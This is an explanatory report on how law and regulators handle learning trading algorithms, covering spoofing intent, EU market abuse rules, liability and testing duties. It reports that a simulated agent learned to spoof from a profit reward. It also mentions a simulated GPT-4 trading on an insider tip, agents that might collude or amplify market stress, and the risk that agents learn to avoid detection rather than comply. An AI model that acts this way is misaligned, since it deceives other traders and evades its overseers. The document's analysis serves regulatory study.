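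A change in the rebates brokers earn can further test whether rebates drive their choice of exchange. In 2024 the SEC adopted a lower cap on the fees that fund rebates, a tenth of a cent a share for most stocks. FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules* reports that exchanges now have until November 2027 to comply. If brokers then move their limit orders to exchanges where those orders fill more often, rebates were probably driving their earlier choices. A smaller minimum price step takes effect at the same time for some stocks and could also change where orders fill, but researchers will be able to study the lower fees separately in stocks that keep the existing one-cent step under the SEC's order.

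## Law and supervision of trading algorithms

A cap on exchange fees changes what a broker can earn from its routing program regardless of the broker's intent, but much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent. When a program learns its own strategy, there may be nobody with the intent the law requires.

### Intent to cancel

US commodities law has banned spoofing by name since 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under the CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), spoofing requires intent "beyond recklessness", so reckless, negligent or accidental conduct does not count. A trader who changes his mind about an order he wanted filled has not spoofed, but one who means from the start to cancel may be guilty even if part of the order fills. A single order can be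 enough.

The same section of the statute contains two bans that require less proof of intent than the spoofing ban. One covers trading that disrupts the closing period, when an exchange sets its settlement price, and requires only recklessness. The other forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, which the CFTC treats as an offence regardless of intent. Congress could therefore have written a spoofing ban that did not depend on intent, but it chose not to.

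Industry groups asked the CFTC to narrow the ban further, to traders who also meant to mislead others. The agency refused, so it has to prove that a trader meant to cancel an order, but not that the trader meant to deceive anyone. As evidence of intent, it looks at market conditions and the trader's pattern of orders, including how often they fill. A trader's instructions to a programmer can also be evidence. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of criminal spoofing, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that would act "like a decoy".

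A firm that rewards a learning agent for profit does not instruct it to spoof. Byrd's simulated agent nonetheless learned to spoof from a reward for profit alone. Byrd notes that such inadvertent spoofing may not violate the ban, because the CFTC excludes reckless conduct from it.

The gap probably narrows once somebody sees what the agent is doing. Suppose a firm's records show that its agent cancels 98 of every 100 large bids just after it sells. A manager who reads this and leaves the agent running knows that the next large bid will almost certainly be cancelled, and an investigator could infer that he intends the cancellation. A manager who never looks is harder to accuse of intent, so the spoofing ban on its own gives firms a reason not to look. A separate CFTC rule against manipulative and deceptive devices covers recklessness and could catch a firm that ignored obvious warnings. A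 firm that took reasonable care and still produced a spoofing agent may have broken neither rule.

### The European test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Its examples include orders that algorithmic strategies place and cancel. Authorities do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. To escape liability, the trader has to show both that there was a legitimate reason for the order and that the order followed a practice the regulator has formally accepted. The UK kept a version of this regulation after leaving the EU.

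| Rule | State of mind required | Does it cover an agent that learned to spoof unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel | Doubtful, unless somebody knew and let it continue |
| US ban on manipulative devices | Intent or recklessness | Possibly, if the firm ignored clear warnings |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | None for misleading signals | Probably |
| EU directive on criminal penalties | Intent, in serious cases | Doubtful |

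A test based on effects still leaves some questions about purpose. A large bid from a pension fund also suggests demand, and the signal is true because the fund wants the shares. Whether a signal is false therefore depends partly on whether the trader was willing to trade. For a person, that is a question about state of mind, but an investigator can test a program by running the same version in a simulator and checking whether it withdraws its bids whenever they are likely to be filled. This requires a preserved copy of the program and a simulated market that reacts realistically.

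### Whether intent and causation still work

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) make the best-known argument that existing law could fail, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*. Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) summarise it in a post of the same title. Research on trading has found deep reinforcement learning to be among the most successful methods, and research on competition has found that the same class of methods can learn tacit collusion. A trading agent could therefore discover old or new forms of abuse that nobody programmed. If the agent is also a "black box", whose developers cannot fully explain or predict its behaviour, liability rules built on intent and causation could stop working, because an authority may be unable to show that anyone intended the abuse or that a particular person's decision caused it.

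They acknowledged in 2021 that most trading systems still combined people and machines, so their argument concerned technology they expected soon. Its point about intent is also weaker when applied to the EU's ban on misleading signals than to the US ban on spoofing.

Another answer is that the law can hold a machine's manager to account, so it does not need to find intent in the machine. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) takes this position. Hall was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He points out that regulators already hold trading managers to the rules of conduct, so managers must make sure that their algorithms comply. He also argues that managers cannot excuse a model's behaviour by saying that it differed from a simplified explanation of the model, because a manager who chooses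 a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever the extra complexity does.

This answer identifies somebody to hold responsible, but not what they must have known or done wrong. In a follow-up paper, *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, Azzutti (2022) proposed a definition of manipulation centred on harm, several layers of liability, and private "bounty-hunters" to help public authorities enforce the law.

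The fine needed to deter market manipulation can depend heavily on whether regulators must prove intent or only effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent could earn a firm $10 million by misleading other traders, and that regulators would notice half of such cases. If they had to prove intent, and could do so in one noticed case in ten, the firm would have a 5 percent chance of a fine, which would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the gain. If they had to prove only the effect, and always could, the chance would be 50 percent and a fine above $20 million would be enough.

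That advantage disappears if regulators rarely notice the manipulation. If they noticed only one case in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $200 million even if the law required no proof of intent. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that detection is a problem in Europe, where trading is spread across borders and venues. It concludes that EU law fails to make manipulators pay the costs of their conduct, so the market bears them. An effects-based ban therefore also needs a means of detecting violations.

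### Who answers for the harm

In law and economics, an agency problem arises when someone who acts for another person, such as a chief executive acting for shareholders, pursues his own interests instead. *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, a July 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by Emory University professor Wei Jiang, describes a version without self-interest. In her example, a program buys back a company's shares. Without being told to cheat, it finds the most profitable times to buy, and these produce a pattern indistinguishable from insider trading.

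The usual remedies for agency problems include pay, disclosure and the threat of punishment. Jiang argues that these depend on the agent having motives, which a program does not have. But the firm that runs the program does, so a fine can still act as a deterrent by giving the firm a reason to change the program's reward or restrict its actions.

Jiang describes an approach in which the firm or the developer could be liable for harm that was reasonably likely, even if nobody intended it. This resembles product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it meant no harm. Firms would then have a reason to test a system in unusual situations before using it. Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, agrees that the traditional legal tests can fail but sees problems with strict liability. He prefers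 a sliding scale, on which liability is easier to establish when a system is less transparent and less closely supervised.

Others would give firms a defence. EU law already protects a company from liability for insider dealing if it had effective barriers that kept the inside information from the person who traded. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues for extending this protection to AI. A firm could defend itself by showing that strict data controls and continuous monitoring had prevented its system from taking in or exploiting inside information. In the simulated test of GPT-4, a control on incoming messages could have blocked the tip.

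The choice between liability for outcomes and a defence based on safeguards depends partly on what a court can judge. Under liability for outcomes, the court need not decide whether the safeguards were adequate, but it can punish a careful firm for harm nobody could have foreseen. A defence based on safeguards treats careful firms better, but it makes the safeguards a proxy for safety. A firm could collect policies and test reports that satisfy a court without making its agent less likely to do harm, much as market makers once satisfied a rule requiring them to quote prices by offering to buy shares for a penny.

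In a 2026 note, Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI systems. He argues that existing duties reduce the risk but leave firms exposed, and that firms should adopt their own policies.

Hall expects the trading manager to be held responsible for harmful behaviour by an algorithm. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business, supports that view. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) acknowledges practical difficulties in establishing who is ultimately liable for AI models' decisions.

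US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar in 2018 because his company had written a program for Navinder Sarao, the spoofer accused of contributing to the flash crash. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other counts, and prosecutors dropped them in 2019. It would be harder to convict the developer of a learning agent, who writes a training procedure and may never see the resulting strategy. Regulators can still supervise developers in advance. Since 2017 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has required the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's share-trading algorithms to register as securities traders.

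A client who orders an algorithm to sell without regard to price can hurt others, but usually breaks no rule. US regulators brought no case against Waddell & Reed over its sale in the flash crash. The client often knows less than the broker about how the algorithm works, so the law places most duties to test and limit orders on the firm that sends them to the market.

### Duties to test and limit

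The SEC's market access rule, adopted six months after the flash crash, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let clients do so through them. These brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker, not the client, must control these checks and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

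The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, go further into how firms build and test their programs. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and make sure that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management has to authorise its use. The firm then has to:

- introduce it cautiously, with limits on matters such as the number of instruments and the value of orders
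- monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- watch its own orders for signs of manipulation
- keep a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders
- check every year that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months

These duties fit the failures that regulators had seen. A limit on order size can block a mistyped order, and a kill function can stop a router that keeps sending orders. The duties are less suited to a program that finds a profitable strategy its owner did not intend. Doubling the number of messages tests whether the system can keep up, but not whether it misleads other traders. The ban on unintended behaviour covers learned manipulation in principle, but a firm can find such manipulation only with a suitable test. A test on historical prices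 will miss it. Hall recommends simulated markets in which several agents respond to each other.

If a system keeps learning, the version that trades a month after the test may not be the version that passed it. RTS 6 requires new testing after a substantial update but sets no threshold for how far a network's parameters can move before the change counts as substantial. A firm can avoid the question by freezing the system and testing each new version. Hall understands that some firms go further and use deep learning only to find trading signals, which they then put into more predictable programs.

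Opacity makes compliance harder even when the system no longer changes. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch markets regulator (AFM), has an annex on the articles of RTS 6 that a lack of explainability may affect. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl consider how to regulate a system at every stage from design to use. Azzutti has also compared the EU's duties for firms that use trading algorithms with those its AI Act places on providers of "high-risk" systems, and found the AI Act's duties potentially superior. However, the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading algorithms.

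None of these rules specifies what objective a firm must give its program. A July 2023 proposal by the US SEC came closer. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. For example, a firm whose app steered customers towards trades that earned the firm more money would have had to change the app, rather than just tell customers about the conflict. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include simple spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. The rule would have protected a firm's own customers but done little for other traders or the public.

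### What supervisors expect

Supervisors can question firms in private and see data that outsiders cannot, so their judgement has some value even when they publish no measurements. But most of their statements about learning agents concern the future. Hall called his speech an extended thought experiment and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market.

Hall imagined two trading agents based on deep neural networks. One of them, "Val", trades on differences between an asset's price and its underlying value. It makes prices more accurate in calm periods, so it draws money away from human traders. But if successful firms converge on similar models, a surprise can make them all sell at once. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run by celebrated economists that nearly collapsed in 1998.

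"Flo" predicts what other traders will do, especially when their limits force them to buy or sell. It profits from sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers, so it may learn to make them larger or more frequent. Hall is concerned that this behaviour could stay hidden until a shock. Suppose two versions of an agent earn the same on 249 trading days, but one earns $2 million more on the year's one day of panic by selling into the fall. Training on the whole year favours that version, although a test on any calm day would show no difference.

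Hall cites the CoastRunners boat as an extreme case of the same problem. Traders pursue returns, which are only a proxy for the stable and efficient market the public wants. He suggests training agents on the regulator's rule book, as Anthropic trained a language model to follow written principles. He adds that firms would have to test whether the agent had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

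In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee adopted much of this argument in a report. It warned that models might learn that stress brings more opportunities for profit, and so act to make stress more likely. They might also collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or being aware of it. A whole firm can also act like a narrow optimiser. The Committee explained that firms can endanger the system when they lack the information or the incentive to consider their collective effect.

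The report adds the committee's authority to Hall's argument but little independent evidence, since Hall sat on the committee and the report cites his speech. Simulations in which trading agents spoofed the market make the concern more plausible, though the agents moved the price of a single share and did not set off a general crisis.

A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to have adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out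 when AI agents would trade as a herd. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one devoted to AI trading.

In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents could amplify a shock if they responded in similar ways to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. Simulations could test whether an agent's objective could include public policy aims. Including those aims would directly address their omission, but only if somebody could measure the agent's effect on stability well enough to reward it, and any such measure would be another proxy.

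### How much freedom trading firms allow

The surveys and interviews that supervisors cite suggest that few firms let learning systems trade without supervision:

| Evidence | Who it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AFM survey, cited by Hall in 2024 | Dutch firms that trade with their own money | Machine learning was common, but mostly as simple regression, not neural networks |
| Survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | UK financial firms of all kinds | 55 percent of AI uses involved some autonomous decisions; 2 percent were fully autonomous |
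| Bank of England interviews, 2025 | High-speed trading firms and some hedge funds | Neural networks, where used, mostly worked within fixed rules and with a person involved |
| Industry review, cited by Breeden in June 2026 | Trading firms | Autonomous AI mostly did lower-risk work such as research |

The 55 percent figure is a share of AI uses, not of firms, and those uses include customer service and fraud detection. It does not show that more than half of trading systems make their own decisions.

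The Dutch finding is most relevant to learned manipulation. A regression that predicts the next price does not try out actions and learn which are profitable, so it cannot discover spoofing as Byrd's agent did. But the Dutch firms' models based their predictions on the size and balance of the order book, as did the simulated traders that the agent misled. Models that a learning agent might deceive were therefore more common than learning agents. Most of the firms also thought that reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

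The Bank's report gives practical reasons for the caution. An autonomous strategy has to decide when to trade, how much to trade and how to respond to others, which takes far more good data than predicting a price. Many markets do not have enough, and a network can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Firms would bear the resulting losses themselves, so they have a reason to be careful. They have less reason when the agent makes money and the harm falls on other people.

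All of this evidence comes from what firms told supervisors or industry bodies, and firms have reason to say little about profitable secrets. The Bank wants more responses from sectors under-represented in its survey and plans a new edition in 2026. The evidence also ages quickly. According to the report, over half of the patents filed by high-speed and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, which shows where these firms are investing but not what they already use.

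No regulator appears to have brought a case over manipulation that a trading system learned by itself. The SEC's early AI cases included fines in 2024 against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, which is ordinary false advertising. The lack of a case is consistent with the surveys, but it is weak evidence that no such manipulation has occurred. Regulators might not notice it, might treat it as ordinary spoofing, or, in the United States, might be unable to prove intent. Officials have documented harm from fixed-rule algorithms, but the harm supervisors fear from learning agents is still a forecast.

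### Stopping the whole market

Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve every action an agent takes. She suggested research into guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose them as a rule.

An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) suggested building circuit breakers into the AI tools, so that the tools would stop before any risk of manipulation arose. This would work only as well as the breakers could recognise manipulation in advance. A market-wide stop can respond to a simpler signal, such as a sudden fall in prices. Existing trading pauses already do this, whatever caused the fall, so a stop designed for AI would improve on them only if it acted earlier or more selectively.

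An exchange could act selectively only if it knew which orders came from the faulty models. EU rules already require trading firms to label orders from algorithms and to identify the algorithm and the person responsible. The labels do not show whether an algorithm learned its strategy or whether several firms rely on the same underlying model. Supervisors would need that information to find a fault that many firms share.

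Stopping only the AI traders could make a fall in prices worse. In the flash crash, firms worsened the fall by switching off their trading programs. If learning agents came to supply most of a market's bids, an exchange that stopped them would have to restrain sellers too.
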